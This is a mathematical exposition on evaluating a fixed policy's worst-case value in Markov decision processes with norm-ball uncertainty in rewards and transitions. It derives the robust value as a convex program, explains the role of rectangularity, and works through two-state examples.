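# Worst-case evaluation of a fixed policy as a convex program: norm-ball uncertainty in rewards and transitions

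## Background: the value of a fixed policy and uncertainty as a norm ball

Robust policy evaluation computes how badly a given decision rule can do when the model of its surroundings is only approximately right. The model is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a system that moves at random from state to state while someone takes actions and collects rewards. Operations researchers have used these processes since the 1950s, often to manage stock. In that case, the state is the number of items in the warehouse, the action is the size of the next order, the reward is the day's profit, and tomorrow's stock depends on chance demand. A manager with a fixed ordering rule and exact demand probabilities can find the rule's long-run profit by solving a system of linear equations. If the probabilities come from a few months of sales, the manager may instead want the lowest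 profit the rule would make under any model close to the estimate. When "close" means "within a ball of some norm", the manager can find this profit by solving a linear or convex program in which each ball becomes an explicit penalty.

### The value of a fixed policy

A finite discounted Markov decision process has a finite set of states $\mathcal S$ and a finite set of actions $\mathcal A$. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ earns a reward $r(s,a)$ and leads to state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. A discount factor $\gamma$ with $0\le\gamma<1$ multiplies a reward received $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, and a starting distribution $\mu_0$ gives the probability of beginning in each state. A policy is a rule for picking actions, which may in general depend on the whole past. Here we consider stationary randomised policies. Such a policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability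 $\pi(a\mid s)$, which is the same at every visit.

The value function of $\pi$ is the expected discounted reward from each starting state,

$$v^\pi(s)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big],$$

and the return of the policy is the average $\sum_s\mu_0(s)v^\pi(s)$. Some authors let the reward depend on the next state as well. With a known model this adds nothing, because one can replace the reward by its expectation over next states. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, warns that the replacement fails in general once the transitions are uncertain, since the expectation then moves with them. Attaching rewards to state-action pairs from the start avoids the difficulty.

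Once the policy is fixed there is nothing left to choose, and the process reduces to a Markov chain with rewards. Its ingredients are averages over the policy's actions:

$$r^\pi(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a),\qquad P^\pi(s'\mid s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

The value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the chain goes next. In vector form this is a linear system with as many equations as states:

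$$v^\pi=r^\pi+\gamma P^\pi v^\pi,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v^\pi=(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}r^\pi .$$

Each row of $P^\pi$ sums to one, so the largest eigenvalue of $\gamma P^\pi$ in absolute value is $\gamma$. Because $\gamma<1$, the inverse of $I-\gamma P^\pi$ exists and equals the series $I+\gamma P^\pi+\gamma^2(P^\pi)^2+\dots$.

The right-hand side of the system can be evaluated at any vector $v$, not only the true value. The map $T^\pi v=r^\pi+\gamma P^\pi v$ is the Bellman operator of the policy. Its output at $s$ is the expected payoff of following $\pi$ for one step and then stopping with a final reward $v(s')$, discounted once. Most of the theory relies on two properties of this operator. It is monotone, meaning that if $u\le v$ in every state, then $T^\pi u\le T^\pi v$, because probabilities are non-negative. It is also a contraction, meaning that if $u$ and $v$ differ by at most $d$ in any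 state, then $T^\pi u$ and $T^\pi v$ differ by at most $\gamma d$, because an average of differences cannot exceed the largest of them. Repeated application to any starting guess therefore converges to a single fixed point, which is $v^\pi$ because $v^\pi$ solves the linear system.

Monotonicity also turns the value into the solution of a linear program. Suppose some vector satisfies $v\le T^\pi v$. Applying $T^\pi$ to both sides gives $T^\pi v\le (T^\pi)^2v$, and continuing in this way gives $v\le (T^\pi)^k v$ for every $k$. The right-hand side tends to $v^\pi$, so $v\le v^\pi$ in every state. Since $v^\pi$ satisfies the inequality itself, with equality, it is the largest vector that does:

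$$\max_{v}\ \sum_s\mu_0(s)v(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v(s)\le r^\pi(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P^\pi(s'\mid s)\,v(s')\ \text{ for all } s .$$

If the weights $\mu_0(s)$ are all positive, $v^\pi$ is the only solution. If a state has weight zero and the process never reaches it from the positively weighted states, its value could be too low without lowering the objective. The mirror-image program, which minimises over vectors with $v\ge T^\pi v$, has the same solution for a single known model, but only the maximising form carries over to worst cases.

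The dual of this program has one variable per state, and its only feasible point is the vector of expected discounted numbers of visits to each state. Multiplying the entry for $s$ by $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the occupancy measure $\mu^\pi(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The return is $\sum_{s,a}\mu^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, which is linear in the rewards but not in the transitions, because the occupancy measure depends on them.

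A process with two states and two actions is enough to see all this by hand. In state 1, action $a$ pays 2 and action $b$ pays 0. In state 2 both actions pay 0. Every action in either state leads to state 1 or state 2 with probability 0.5 each. The discount factor is 0.5, the policy picks each action with probability 0.5, and the process starts in either state with probability 0.5. The policy's expected immediate reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, so the system is

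$$v(1)=1+0.25\,v(1)+0.25\,v(2),\qquad v(2)=0.25\,v(1)+0.25\,v(2).$$

Adding the two equations gives $v(1)+v(2)=2$, so $v(1)=1.5$ and $v(2)=0.5$, and the return is 1. The linear program replaces the equalities with $\le$ constraints. Adding these gives $v(1)+v(2)\le 2$, and the same values attain this bound. The occupancy measure puts 0.5 on each of the four state-action pairs. Only one pair has a nonzero reward, which is 2, so the return is again $0.5\times 2=1$.

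### What an estimation error does to the value

Transition probabilities are usually estimated from counts of past transitions, so they have sampling error. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, observed that practitioners ignored this error and treated the estimate as the truth, although the optimal policy is quite sensitive to it and performance can suffer seriously. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, likewise motivated their work by noting that the estimates are far from accurate in many practical problems. Both papers are about choosing a policy, but estimation error also affects the value of a policy already chosen.

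A short calculation shows how. Write $P_0,r_0$ for the estimated or nominal model and $v_0$ for the policy's value under it, and let $P,r$ be the true model with value $v$. Subtracting one linear system from the other and rearranging gives

$$v-v_0=(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}\Big[(r^\pi-r_0^\pi)+\gamma\,(P^\pi-P_0^\pi)\,v_0\Big].$$

The bracket is the one-step error, and the inverse in front adds up that error over all future visits. Each row of the inverse sums to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so a one-step error of $\varepsilon$ in every state becomes an error of $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in the value.

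In the two-state process, suppose that the true probability of moving to state 1 is 0.4 in every row, but the estimate was 0.5. An error of this size is not unusual, since it is one standard deviation of the estimate when a row with equal probabilities has been visited 25 times. The one-step error is $0.5\times0.1\times(0.5-1.5)=-0.05$. Multiplying it by the factor of 2 gives a drop of 0.1 in both values, to 1.4 and 0.4. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same shift lowers both values by 9.9, from 50.5 and 49.5.

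The bracket also shows how much each error matters. An error in an action's reward is weighted by the probability that the policy takes that action. An error in a transition row is weighted the same way, but its effect also depends on how much the values of the next states differ. If states 1 and 2 had the same value, moving probability between them would have no effect.

### Uncertainty sets and the robust value

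Instead of a single model, one can work with a set $\mathcal U$ of models that the data leave plausible. This is the uncertainty set. The robust value of a policy at a state is its lowest value over the set,

$$v^{\pi,\mathcal U}(s)=\min_{(P,r)\in\mathcal U} v^\pi_{P,r}(s),$$

where $v^\pi_{P,r}$ is the value function under the model $(P,r)$. The minimum exists whenever the set is closed and bounded, since the value varies continuously with the model. The literature often describes the problem as a game in which an adversary, or "Nature", sees the policy and then picks the worst model in the set.

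The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the value to be minimised contains products of the transition probabilities being varied. Grand-Clément works out a five-state case in which the value contains the product of two separate transition parameters, and notes that the return is in general not a convex function of the transitions. A convex uncertainty set is therefore not enough to make the problem easy. It helps to restrict how errors in different parts of the model may depend on one another.

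An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if it is a Cartesian product over states, $\mathcal U=\times_{s}\,\mathcal U_s$. Each state then has its own error budget, which its actions share, so errors at one state do not limit errors at another. In the two-state process, the nominal rewards of actions $a$ and $b$ in state 1 are $(2,0)$, and a shared budget could allow every pair in the disc of radius $\alpha$ around that point. At the disc's lowest point, the reward of $b$ has fallen by the full $\alpha$ and the reward of $a$ is unchanged.

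An sa-rectangular set gives every state-action pair its own budget. In the same plane, each reward may now move by up to $\alpha$ regardless of the other, so the disc becomes a square with sides of length $2\alpha$. At the lower left corner, both rewards have fallen by $\alpha$, which is impossible within the disc. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular, because a product over state-action pairs is also a product over states.

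An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if, for any two models in the set, replacing the first model's parameters at any one state with the second's gives a model that is also in the set. A set fails this test if the same unknown number governs the transitions out of two different states, for example when demand on Mondays and demand on Tuesdays depend on one unknown trend. Without rectangularity, even evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard, and Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) showed that s- and sa-rectangular sets are the only tractable ones if the rewards may be arbitrary.

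The idea of letting transition probabilities vary within a set goes back at least to Satia and Lave in 1973, who confined them to a polytope. Iyengar, in a report later published as Iyengar (2005) in *Mathematics of Operations Research*, attached a set of distributions to each state-action pair and took the name "rectangularity" from work in economics on decision makers with several priors. The true model may be fixed but unknown, or it may change within the set from one visit to the next, which gives the adversary more freedom. Iyengar proved that both assumptions give a stationary policy the same worst-case value. Such a policy behaves identically at every visit to a state, so the same transition probabilities are worst every time.

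Nilim and El Ghaoui independently developed a similar theory, and their full journal article also appeared in 2005. They gave a recursion for the worst-case cost of a given policy, with particular attention to sets that are statistically sensible and still easy to compute with. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, built the set from an observation history as a confidence region for the unknown parameters, so that the policy's worst case over the region bounds its true value with a chosen probability. Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, centred the uncertainty set on the nominal model, writing it as $(P_0+\mathcal P)\times(r_0+\mathcal R)$, where $\mathcal P$ and $\mathcal R$ contain the possible errors. If these error sets are balls, the worst case at each state has a closed form.

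### Balls, dual norms and support functions

The $p$-norm of a vector $x$ is $\|x\|_p=(\sum_i|x_i|^p)^{1/p}$ for $1\le p<\infty$, and $\|x\|_\infty=\max_i|x_i|$. The ball of radius $\alpha$ is the set of vectors with $\|x\|_p\le\alpha$. In an s-rectangular model with ball uncertainty, the reward errors at state $s$ (deviations from the nominal rewards) form a vector with one entry per action, which lies in a ball of radius $\alpha_s$. The transition errors at $s$ form a vector with one entry for every action and next state, which lies in a ball of radius $\beta_s$. In the sa-rectangular version, each state-action pair has its own radii $\alpha_{sa}$ and $\beta_{sa}$. The reward error of a pair is a single number, so the choice of $p$ makes no difference for rewards in this version. An s-rectangular ball of rewards with $p=\infty$ is a box, so it is also sa-rectangular.

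The adversary's problem at one state is to choose an error vector that lowers a sum of products as far as possible. For rewards the products are of reward errors and action probabilities. For transitions they also involve the values of the next states. In both cases the quantity to compute is an extreme inner product over a set, for which convex analysis has a standard tool. The support function of a set $C$ is

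$$\sigma_C(y)=\max_{x\in C}\ \langle x,y\rangle,\qquad \langle x,y\rangle=\sum_i x_iy_i .$$

Nilim and El Ghaoui used the support function in this role. They worked with costs, for which the worst case is a maximum. In their recursion, the worst-case cost of a policy at one stage is the immediate cost plus the support function of the set of transition rows, evaluated at the next stage's costs. With rewards, the worst case is a minimum, which a change of sign converts to a maximum: $\min_{x\in C}\langle x,y\rangle=-\sigma_C(-y)$.

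For a ball the support function is easy to find. The dual norm $\|y\|_*$ of a norm is the largest inner product that $y$ can have with a vector in the unit ball of that norm. A ball of radius $\alpha$ is the unit ball stretched by $\alpha$, so its support function is $\alpha\|y\|_*$, whatever the norm. What remains is to identify the dual of the $p$-norm, and Hölder's inequality does that. It states that

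$$|\langle x,y\rangle|\le\|x\|_p\,\|y\|_q\qquad\text{whenever}\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

where $p=1$ goes with $q=\infty$ and the other way round. For $p=2$ this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For $p=1$ it says only that a sum of products is at most the largest $|y_i|$ times the sum of the $|x_i|$. Every $x$ in the ball therefore satisfies $\langle x,y\rangle\le\alpha\|y\|_q$, and the support function cannot exceed that bound.

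To see that it reaches the bound one needs a vector in the ball that attains it. For $1<p<\infty$ and $y\neq0$, take

$$x_i=\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(y_i)\,\frac{|y_i|^{q-1}}{\|y\|_q^{\,q-1}} .$$

Because $(q-1)p=q$, this vector has $p$-norm $\alpha$, and its inner product with $y$ is $\alpha\|y\|_q^q/\|y\|_q^{q-1}=\alpha\|y\|_q$. With $p=2$ it is $y$ rescaled to length $\alpha$. With $p=1$ the maximiser puts the whole radius on one coordinate where $|y_i|$ is largest, and with $p=\infty$ it moves every coordinate by $\alpha$ in the direction of the sign of $y_i$. The results for $y=(3,-4)$ are as follows.

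| Norm of the ball | Shape in the plane | Dual norm | Support function at $(3,-4)$ | Vector that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p=1$ | diamond | $q=\infty$, largest absolute entry | $4\alpha$ | $(0,-\alpha)$ |
| $p=2$ | disc | $q=2$, Euclidean length | $5\alpha$ | $(0.6\alpha,-0.8\alpha)$ |
| $p=\infty$ | square | $q=1$, sum of absolute entries | $7\alpha$ | $(\alpha,-\alpha)$ |

For a given radius the ball grows with $p$, and the support function grows with it.

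A ball contains $-x$ whenever it contains $x$, so the smallest inner product is the largest with its sign reversed. Over a ball centred at a nominal vector $c$,

$$\min_{\|x-c\|_p\le\alpha}\langle x,y\rangle=\langle c,y\rangle-\alpha\|y\|_q .$$

The first term is the result under the nominal model, and the second is the penalty for not knowing the model exactly. The formula applies directly to rewards. A ball around a row of transition probabilities, however, also contains invalid rows, with negative entries or entries that do not sum to one. Minimising over the whole ball can therefore give a lower result than any valid model would produce.

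## From a worst case to constraints: the robust value as the largest feasible vector

Under a single known model, the value of a policy is the largest vector that lies below its own Bellman update. The robust value has the same description, except that the vector must lie below the update of every model in the uncertainty set. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, stated this for randomised policies with uncertain rewards and transitions. If the starting distribution gives every state a positive probability, the robust value $v^{\pi,\mathcal U}$ is the solution of

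$$\max_{v}\ \sum_s\mu_0(s)v(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v\le T^\pi_{P,r}\,v\ \text{ for all }(P,r)\in\mathcal U ,$$

where $T^\pi_{P,r}$ is the Bellman operator of the policy under the model $(P,r)$. They call a vector that satisfies all the constraints robust feasible. They present the result as a slight extension of a lemma by Iyengar, which covered deterministic policies and uncertain transitions only. Their statement does not mention rectangularity, but the result depends on it.

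The program avoids the products of unknown transition probabilities that make the original minimisation difficult. Each constraint involves only one step, so for a fixed $v$ it is linear in the rewards and transition probabilities.

### The proof

The proof uses the robust Bellman operator, which takes the worst one-step update in each state separately:

$$(T^{\pi,\mathcal U}v)(s)=\min_{(P,r)\in\mathcal U}\Big[r^\pi(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P^\pi(s'\mid s)\,v(s')\Big].$$

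Like an ordinary Bellman operator, this operator is monotone and a contraction. If $u\le v$, every model's update of $u$ is at most its update of $v$, so the lowest update of $u$ is at most the lowest update of $v$. If $u$ and $v$ differ by at most $d$ in every state, each model's updates of $u$ and $v$ differ by at most $\gamma d$, and so do the lowest updates. Because the operator is a contraction, it has a unique fixed point $\hat v$.

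This fixed point is a lower bound on the policy's value under every model in the set. For any such model, $\hat v=T^{\pi,\mathcal U}\hat v\le T^\pi_{P,r}\hat v$, and the argument for a single model then gives $\hat v\le v^\pi_{P,r}$. Minimising over the models gives $\hat v\le v^{\pi,\mathcal U}$. So far, we have assumed only that the set is closed and bounded.

The reverse inequality needs rectangularity. At each state, some model attains the minimum in the robust update of $\hat v$. We can build a combined model by taking each state's rewards and transition rows from that state's own worst model. Because $\mathcal U$ is a product over states, the combined model is also in $\mathcal U$. Its ordinary Bellman operator maps $\hat v$ to $T^{\pi,\mathcal U}\hat v=\hat v$, so $\hat v$ is the value of the policy under this model. Therefore $\hat v$ cannot be lower than the robust value, so the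 two are equal and the combined model is worst for every starting state.

A vector is robust feasible exactly when $v\le T^{\pi,\mathcal U}v$. Since $T^{\pi,\mathcal U}$ is monotone, such a vector satisfies $v\le (T^{\pi,\mathcal U})^kv$ for every $k$, and since the operator is a contraction, the right-hand side tends to $v^{\pi,\mathcal U}$. Every robust feasible vector is therefore at most the robust value in every state, and the robust value is also feasible. If all starting weights are positive, any other feasible vector has a strictly lower objective, which proves the result.

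Any positive weights lead to the same vector, and Grand-Clément maximises the sum of the values. With some zero weights, the optimal objective is still the worst-case return, but the solution may not be unique, just as for a single model. Similarly, when the process starts in one given state, several models may have the same lowest return but different values in states that the process never visits. The robust value is the smallest of these value functions in every state.

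The published proof takes a slightly different route, and its first version contains an error. Let $v$ be robust feasible and $w$ the robust value. In the appendix to *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, the proof replaces $T^{\pi,\mathcal U}v-T^{\pi,\mathcal U}w$ by $T^{\pi,\mathcal U}(v-w)$, as if the robust operator were linear. Linearity fails even for a single transition row without rewards or discounting. Suppose the probability of moving to state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, with $v=(0,0)$ and $w=(1,0)$. The lowest expected next value is 0 for $v$ and 0.4 for $w$, a difference of $-0.4$, but the lowest expected value of $v-w=(-1,0)$ is $-0.6$.

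The 2023 version by Derman and colleagues repairs the step by choosing a model before subtracting. For any $\varepsilon>0$, take a model $(P_\varepsilon,r_\varepsilon)$ whose update of $w$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the worst in every state. Such a model exists because the set is rectangular. Then

$$v-w\;\le\; T^\pi_{P_\varepsilon,r_\varepsilon}v-T^\pi_{P_\varepsilon,r_\varepsilon}w+\varepsilon\;=\;\gamma P^\pi_\varepsilon(v-w)+\varepsilon .$$

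Repeated substitution gives $v-w\le\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and since $\varepsilon$ was arbitrary, $v\le w$. The corrected text still attributes the equality to linearity of the whole Bellman operator, but that operator is not linear either, because it adds a reward. The argument still holds with the linear part $\gamma P^\pi_\varepsilon$, because the rewards cancel in the subtraction.

### From infinitely many constraints to one per state

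The program has a constraint for every state and every model, and a ball contains infinitely many models. The constraints at a state $s$ all have the same left-hand side, $v(s)$, so they all hold if and only if the one with the lowest right-hand side holds. The single constraint $v(s)\le(T^{\pi,\mathcal U}v)(s)$ can therefore replace them. In robust optimisation, such a replacement is called the robust counterpart.

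Take the two-state process again, in which the policy earns 1 on average in state 1 and nothing in state 2, and the discount factor is 0.5. Suppose that the probability of moving to state 1 may be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 in each state, independently of the other state but the same for both actions. The expected next value is lowest when the probability of the better state is 0.4, and it then equals $\tfrac12(v(1)+v(2))-0.1\,|v(1)-v(2)|$. The robust counterparts are

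$$v(1)\le 1+0.25\,v(1)+0.25\,v(2)-0.05\,|v(1)-v(2)|,$$
$$v(2)\le 0.25\,v(1)+0.25\,v(2)-0.05\,|v(1)-v(2)|.$$

Both constraints hold with equality at the solution. Subtracting one from the other gives $v(1)-v(2)=1$, and adding them gives $v(1)+v(2)=1.8$. The robust value is therefore $(1.4,\,0.4)$, and the worst-case return is 0.9, compared with a nominal return of 1. The robust program differs from the nominal one only by the penalty $0.05\,|v(1)-v(2)|$ in each constraint.

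The same step works for any uncertainty set centred on a nominal model. Write the models at state $s$ as the nominal rewards plus an error $\rho_s\in\mathcal R_s$ and the nominal transitions plus an error $D_s\in\mathcal P_s$. The Bellman update at $s$ is then

$$(T^\pi_{P_0,r_0}v)(s)+\langle\rho_s,\pi_s\rangle+\gamma\,\langle D_s,v\cdot\pi_s\rangle ,$$

where $\pi_s$ is the vector of action probabilities at $s$ and $v\cdot\pi_s$ is the table with entries $v(s')\,\pi(a\mid s)$. Both errors enter through inner products, so each minimum is a support function with its sign changed:

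$$v(s)\le r_0^\pi(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_0^\pi(s'\mid s)\,v(s')-\big[\sigma_{\mathcal R_s}(-\pi_s)+\gamma\,\sigma_{\mathcal P_s}(-v\cdot\pi_s)\big]\qquad\text{for all } s .$$

This is the general form of the result in both papers by Derman and her co-authors. They derive it from Fenchel–Rockafellar duality, a theorem that converts a convex minimisation into a maximisation, but it also follows from the definition of the support function alone. If the error sets are norm balls, each support function becomes a radius times a dual norm. The reward penalty then depends only on the policy, while the transition penalty also depends on the value function.

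The two penalties are separate terms because the reward error and the transition error vary independently. If one unknown quantity drove both, as when weak demand lowers today's profit and also changes tomorrow's stock, the pair of errors would range over a joint set. A single support function of that set would then replace the sum of the penalties, and it could not exceed that sum because the joint set contains only pairs that independent errors also allow.

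The formula also assumes that $P_0+\mathcal P$ contains only valid transition matrices, which a full ball does not guarantee. If a matrix has negative entries, its Bellman operator need not be monotone, and the proof fails.

### Why the program is convex and why it maximises

For a fixed model, the right-hand side of a constraint is an affine function of $v$. The robust right-hand side is the minimum of many such functions, so it is concave. The vectors that satisfy $v(s)\le(T^{\pi,\mathcal U}v)(s)$ therefore form a convex set, and since the objective is linear, the program is convex.

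The uncertainty set does not have to be convex. As Grand-Clément notes, the robust operator only minimises linear functions over it, and a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the set's convex hull. In the two-state example, allowing only the probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 gives the same answer, and each absolute value then becomes two linear constraints. More generally, the program is linear whenever the set at each state is a polytope, because its corners give finitely many constraints. Euclidean balls lead to curved constraints.

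For a single known model, one can equally well minimise over vectors with $v\ge T^\pi v$. With an uncertainty set there are two ways to reverse the inequality, and neither gives a usable program:

- **A lower bound for every model.** If $v\ge T^\pi_{P,r}v$ has to hold for all models, $v$ must lie above the highest update in each state. The program is still convex, but its solution is the best-case value. In the two-state example, this is $(1.6,\,0.6)$.
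- **A lower bound for the worst model only.** The constraint $v\ge T^{\pi,\mathcal U}v$ does have the robust value as its smallest solution. But the vectors that lie above a concave function need not form a convex set. In the example, $(1.7,\,1.2)$ and $(2.4,\,3.4)$ both satisfy the constraints. Their midpoint, $(2.05,\,2.3)$, does not, because the first constraint requires $v(1)\ge2.075$ there.

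In ordinary planning, by contrast, the model is known and the decision maker picks the best action, so the Bellman operator is a maximum of affine functions. This maximum is convex, so the standard linear program minimises the value subject to lower bounds. Choosing a policy against the worst model combines a maximum with a minimum, and in general neither minimising under lower bounds nor maximising under upper bounds then gives a convex program.

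### The same terms in general linear programs

The dual norms are not peculiar to decision processes. Bertsimas, Pachamanova and Sim (2004), in *Robust linear optimization under general norms*, studied linear programs whose coefficients lie in a norm ball. In the simplest case, a constraint $\langle a,x\rangle\le b$ must hold for every coefficient vector $a$ within distance $\Delta$ of an estimate $\bar a$. The largest possible left-hand side is $\langle\bar a,x\rangle+\Delta\|x\|_*$, so the robust counterpart is

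$$\langle\bar a,x\rangle+\Delta\|x\|_*\le b .$$

Policy evaluation fits this pattern once the unknowns are on one side:

$$v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P^\pi(s'\mid s)\,v(s')\le r^\pi(s).$$

The transition probabilities multiply $v$, so their penalty contains a norm of $v$. The rewards are on the right-hand side and multiply no variable, so their penalty does not involve $v$. The action probabilities appear in both penalties because the uncertain rewards and transition probabilities enter the constraint only as averages over the policy's actions.

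The variables of an ordinary robust linear program usually represent a decision, such as a production plan, that must be made before the true coefficients are known, so it makes sense to require one plan that satisfies the constraints under all coefficients. The variables here represent a value function instead, and each model has its own. The robust value is defined by finding the value under each model and then taking the minimum. The program reverses this order by looking for one vector that is feasible for all models. The proof shows that the order makes no difference when the set is rectangular.

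### The adversary's own decision process

The result can also be read as a statement about an ordinary Markov decision process, with no uncertainty, in which the adversary chooses the actions. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2020) build this process in *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes*. It has the same states, starting distribution and discount factor as the original. An action in state $s$ is a choice of transition rows from the uncertainty set at $s$. The adversary receives the negative of the policy's expected reward, and the next state is drawn from the chosen rows, averaged over the policy's actions. Ho and colleagues treat the reward function as known, but the adversary's action can also include a choice of rewards.

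Let $\bar T$ be the Bellman operator of this new process, with the adversary choosing the best action. For every vector $u$,

$$\bar T u=-T^{\pi,\mathcal U}(-u),$$

because maximising a negative reward is the same as minimising the reward. If $u$ is the fixed point of $\bar T$, then $-u$ is the fixed point of $T^{\pi,\mathcal U}$. The adversary's optimal value is therefore the robust value with its sign reversed. The process usually has infinitely many actions, but the action sets are closed and bounded and the rewards and transitions vary continuously with the action, so standard theory still applies. In particular, the adversary has an optimal strategy that is deterministic and stationary. It consists of one choice of parameters per state, which together make up a single model.

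In this construction, a deterministic stationary strategy may combine any choice in one state with any choice in another, so the set of strategies is the product of the sets at the individual states. It coincides with the set of models only if $\mathcal U$ is s-rectangular. Grand-Clément uses this comparison to explain why finding the best policy for a given model is easy, while finding the worst model for a given policy can be very hard, even though the policy and the transition probabilities play almost symmetric roles in the formula for the return. The problems differ in difficulty because the set of stationary policies is always a product over states, while an uncertainty set need not be.

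The two kinds of rectangularity differ in what the adversary knows when it chooses the transition probabilities. With an sa-rectangular set, the adversary effectively sees the action first, as Ho and colleagues describe it. With an s-rectangular set, it knows the state and the policy but must choose the transition rows for all actions before the policy draws an action.

The robust-feasibility program is the classical linear program of the adversary's process. For an ordinary decision process, the classical program minimises the sum of the values $u(s)$, subject to $u(s)$ being at least the immediate reward plus the discounted expected next value for every state and action. In the adversary's process, the actions are models and $u=-v$. Changing all the signs turns the minimisation into a maximisation and the lower bounds into upper bounds, which gives $v(s)\le(T^\pi_{P,r}v)(s)$ for every state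 and model. The usual algorithms for decision processes can therefore also compute the robust value. Grand-Clément traces the lemma behind this program to d'Epenoux in 1960.

### What the program returns for other sets

One can write the same program for a set $\mathcal U$ that is not rectangular. Let $\mathcal U_s$ contain every combination of rewards and transition rows at state $s$ that occurs in some model in $\mathcal U$. The product $\times_s\,\mathcal U_s$ is the smallest s-rectangular set that contains $\mathcal U$, called its rectangular hull. The constraint at $s$ depends on a model only through the parameters at $s$, so $\mathcal U$ and its hull produce the same constraints. The program therefore returns the robust value for the hull, which is a lower bound on the robust value for $\mathcal U$ because the hull contains $\mathcal U$.

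The bound can be loose even in the two-state process. Let one unknown number $x$ between $-0.1$ and $0.1$ govern both states, so that the probability of moving to state 1 is $0.5+x$ from state 1 and $0.5-x$ from state 2. Solving the linear system for a given $x$ gives

$$v(1)=1.5+\frac{0.5\,x}{1-x},\qquad v(2)=0.5-\frac{0.5\,x}{1-x}.$$

The two values always add up to 2, so with equal starting weights the return is 1 under every model in the set. But in the hull, each state has its own $x$, and the adversary can set the probability of moving to state 1 to 0.4 in both states. The program therefore gives the values $(1.4,\,0.4)$ and a return of 0.9.

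In this example, minimizing the value of each state separately also gives a different result from minimizing the return. The value of state 1 is lowest at $x=-0.1$, at about 1.455, and the value of state 2 is lowest at $x=0.1$, at about 0.444. The average of these two values is about 0.95, which is below the return under any single model in the set. This cannot happen with a rectangular set, because one model is worst for all states.

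Much larger gaps are possible. Grand-Clément proves that evaluation is NP-hard for general convex sets with a construction adapted from Joel Goh and co-authors. A process moves along the edges of a directed graph with $n$ vertices and earns 1 whenever it is at the starting vertex. The uncertainty set contains the transition matrices whose rows and columns each sum to one, so the expected time between visits to the starting vertex is at most $n$. The return is therefore at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, and some matrix attains this bound if and only if the graph has a cycle through all its vertices. Deciding whether a graph has such a cycle is a well-known NP-hard problem.

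The column sums link the rows of different states, and the hull drops that link. For example, with three vertices, edges in both directions between each pair, and a discount factor of 0.9, the lowest return over the original set is $1/(1-0.9^3)$, or about 3.69. The process attains this return by cycling through all three vertices. In the hull, the adversary can leave the starting vertex and move back and forth between the other two forever, which gives a return of 1. As the discount factor approaches 1, the true worst case grows without limit, while the program's answer stays at 1.

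The program is still exact for some sets that are not rectangular, because the proof only requires that a single model be worst in every state at once. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) studies r-rectangular sets, in which every transition row is a known mixture of $r$ unknown distributions over next states. Rows at different states share these distributions, so the set is generally not s-rectangular. But the $r$ distributions vary independently of one another and the mixture weights are non-negative, so an adversary that picks each distribution to minimize the expected next value under it also minimizes the expected next value in every state at once. The paper likewise writes evaluation as a decision process for the adversary, with the $r$ distributions as its states. The argument requires rewards that do not depend on the next state. Otherwise, the same distribution could be the worst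 choice for one state and not for another.

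## Reward uncertainty: a penalty on the action distribution

Suppose that the transition probabilities are exact and only the rewards are uncertain, with the errors $\rho_s$ at each state confined to the ball $\|\rho_s\|_p\le\alpha_s$. The support function of this ball at $-\pi_s$ is $\alpha_s\|\pi_s\|_q$, so the constraint at $s$ becomes

$$v(s)\le r_0^\pi(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_0^\pi(s'\mid s)\,v(s')-\alpha_s\|\pi_s\|_q .$$

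Derman and colleagues state this result for Euclidean balls in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* and extend it to any norm and its dual in the appendix.

For $1<p<\infty$ the reward errors that attain this penalty are

$$\rho_s(a)=-\alpha_s\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\|\pi_s\|_q}\right)^{q-1}.$$

The adversary never raises a reward, and it lowers the rewards of the most likely actions the most. With $p=2$, the reductions are proportional to the action probabilities. With $p=1$, the adversary subtracts all of $\alpha_s$ from the reward of a single most likely action, and with $p=\infty$, it subtracts $\alpha_s$ from every reward.

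Any real number can be a reward, so every vector in the ball is a valid model and the constraint is exact for every norm and radius.

### The robust value as one linear system

Because the penalty does not contain $v$, the program is just the ordinary linear program for a known model with a smaller expected reward in each state, even for a Euclidean ball. All its constraints hold with equality at the robust value, which gives

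$$v^{\pi,\mathcal U}=(I-\gamma P_0^\pi)^{-1}(r_0^\pi-c),\qquad c(s)=\alpha_s\|\pi_s\|_q .$$

Evaluating the policy against the worst rewards means solving one linear system, as with the nominal model. Uncertainty lowers the value by $(I-\gamma P_0^\pi)^{-1}c$, which is $c/(1-\gamma)$ in each state if the penalty $c$ is the same in every state.

In the two-state process with discount factor 0.5, the uniform policy has nominal values $(1.5,\,0.5)$. Suppose the reward uncertainty in each state is a Euclidean ball of radius 0.2. The norm of $(0.5,\,0.5)$ is about 0.707, so the penalty is about 0.141 per step, which lowers the value of each state by about 0.283. The robust value is therefore about $(1.217,\,0.217)$. In state 1, the worst rewards are about 1.859 for action $a$ and $-0.141$ for action $b$, down from nominal rewards of 2 and 0.

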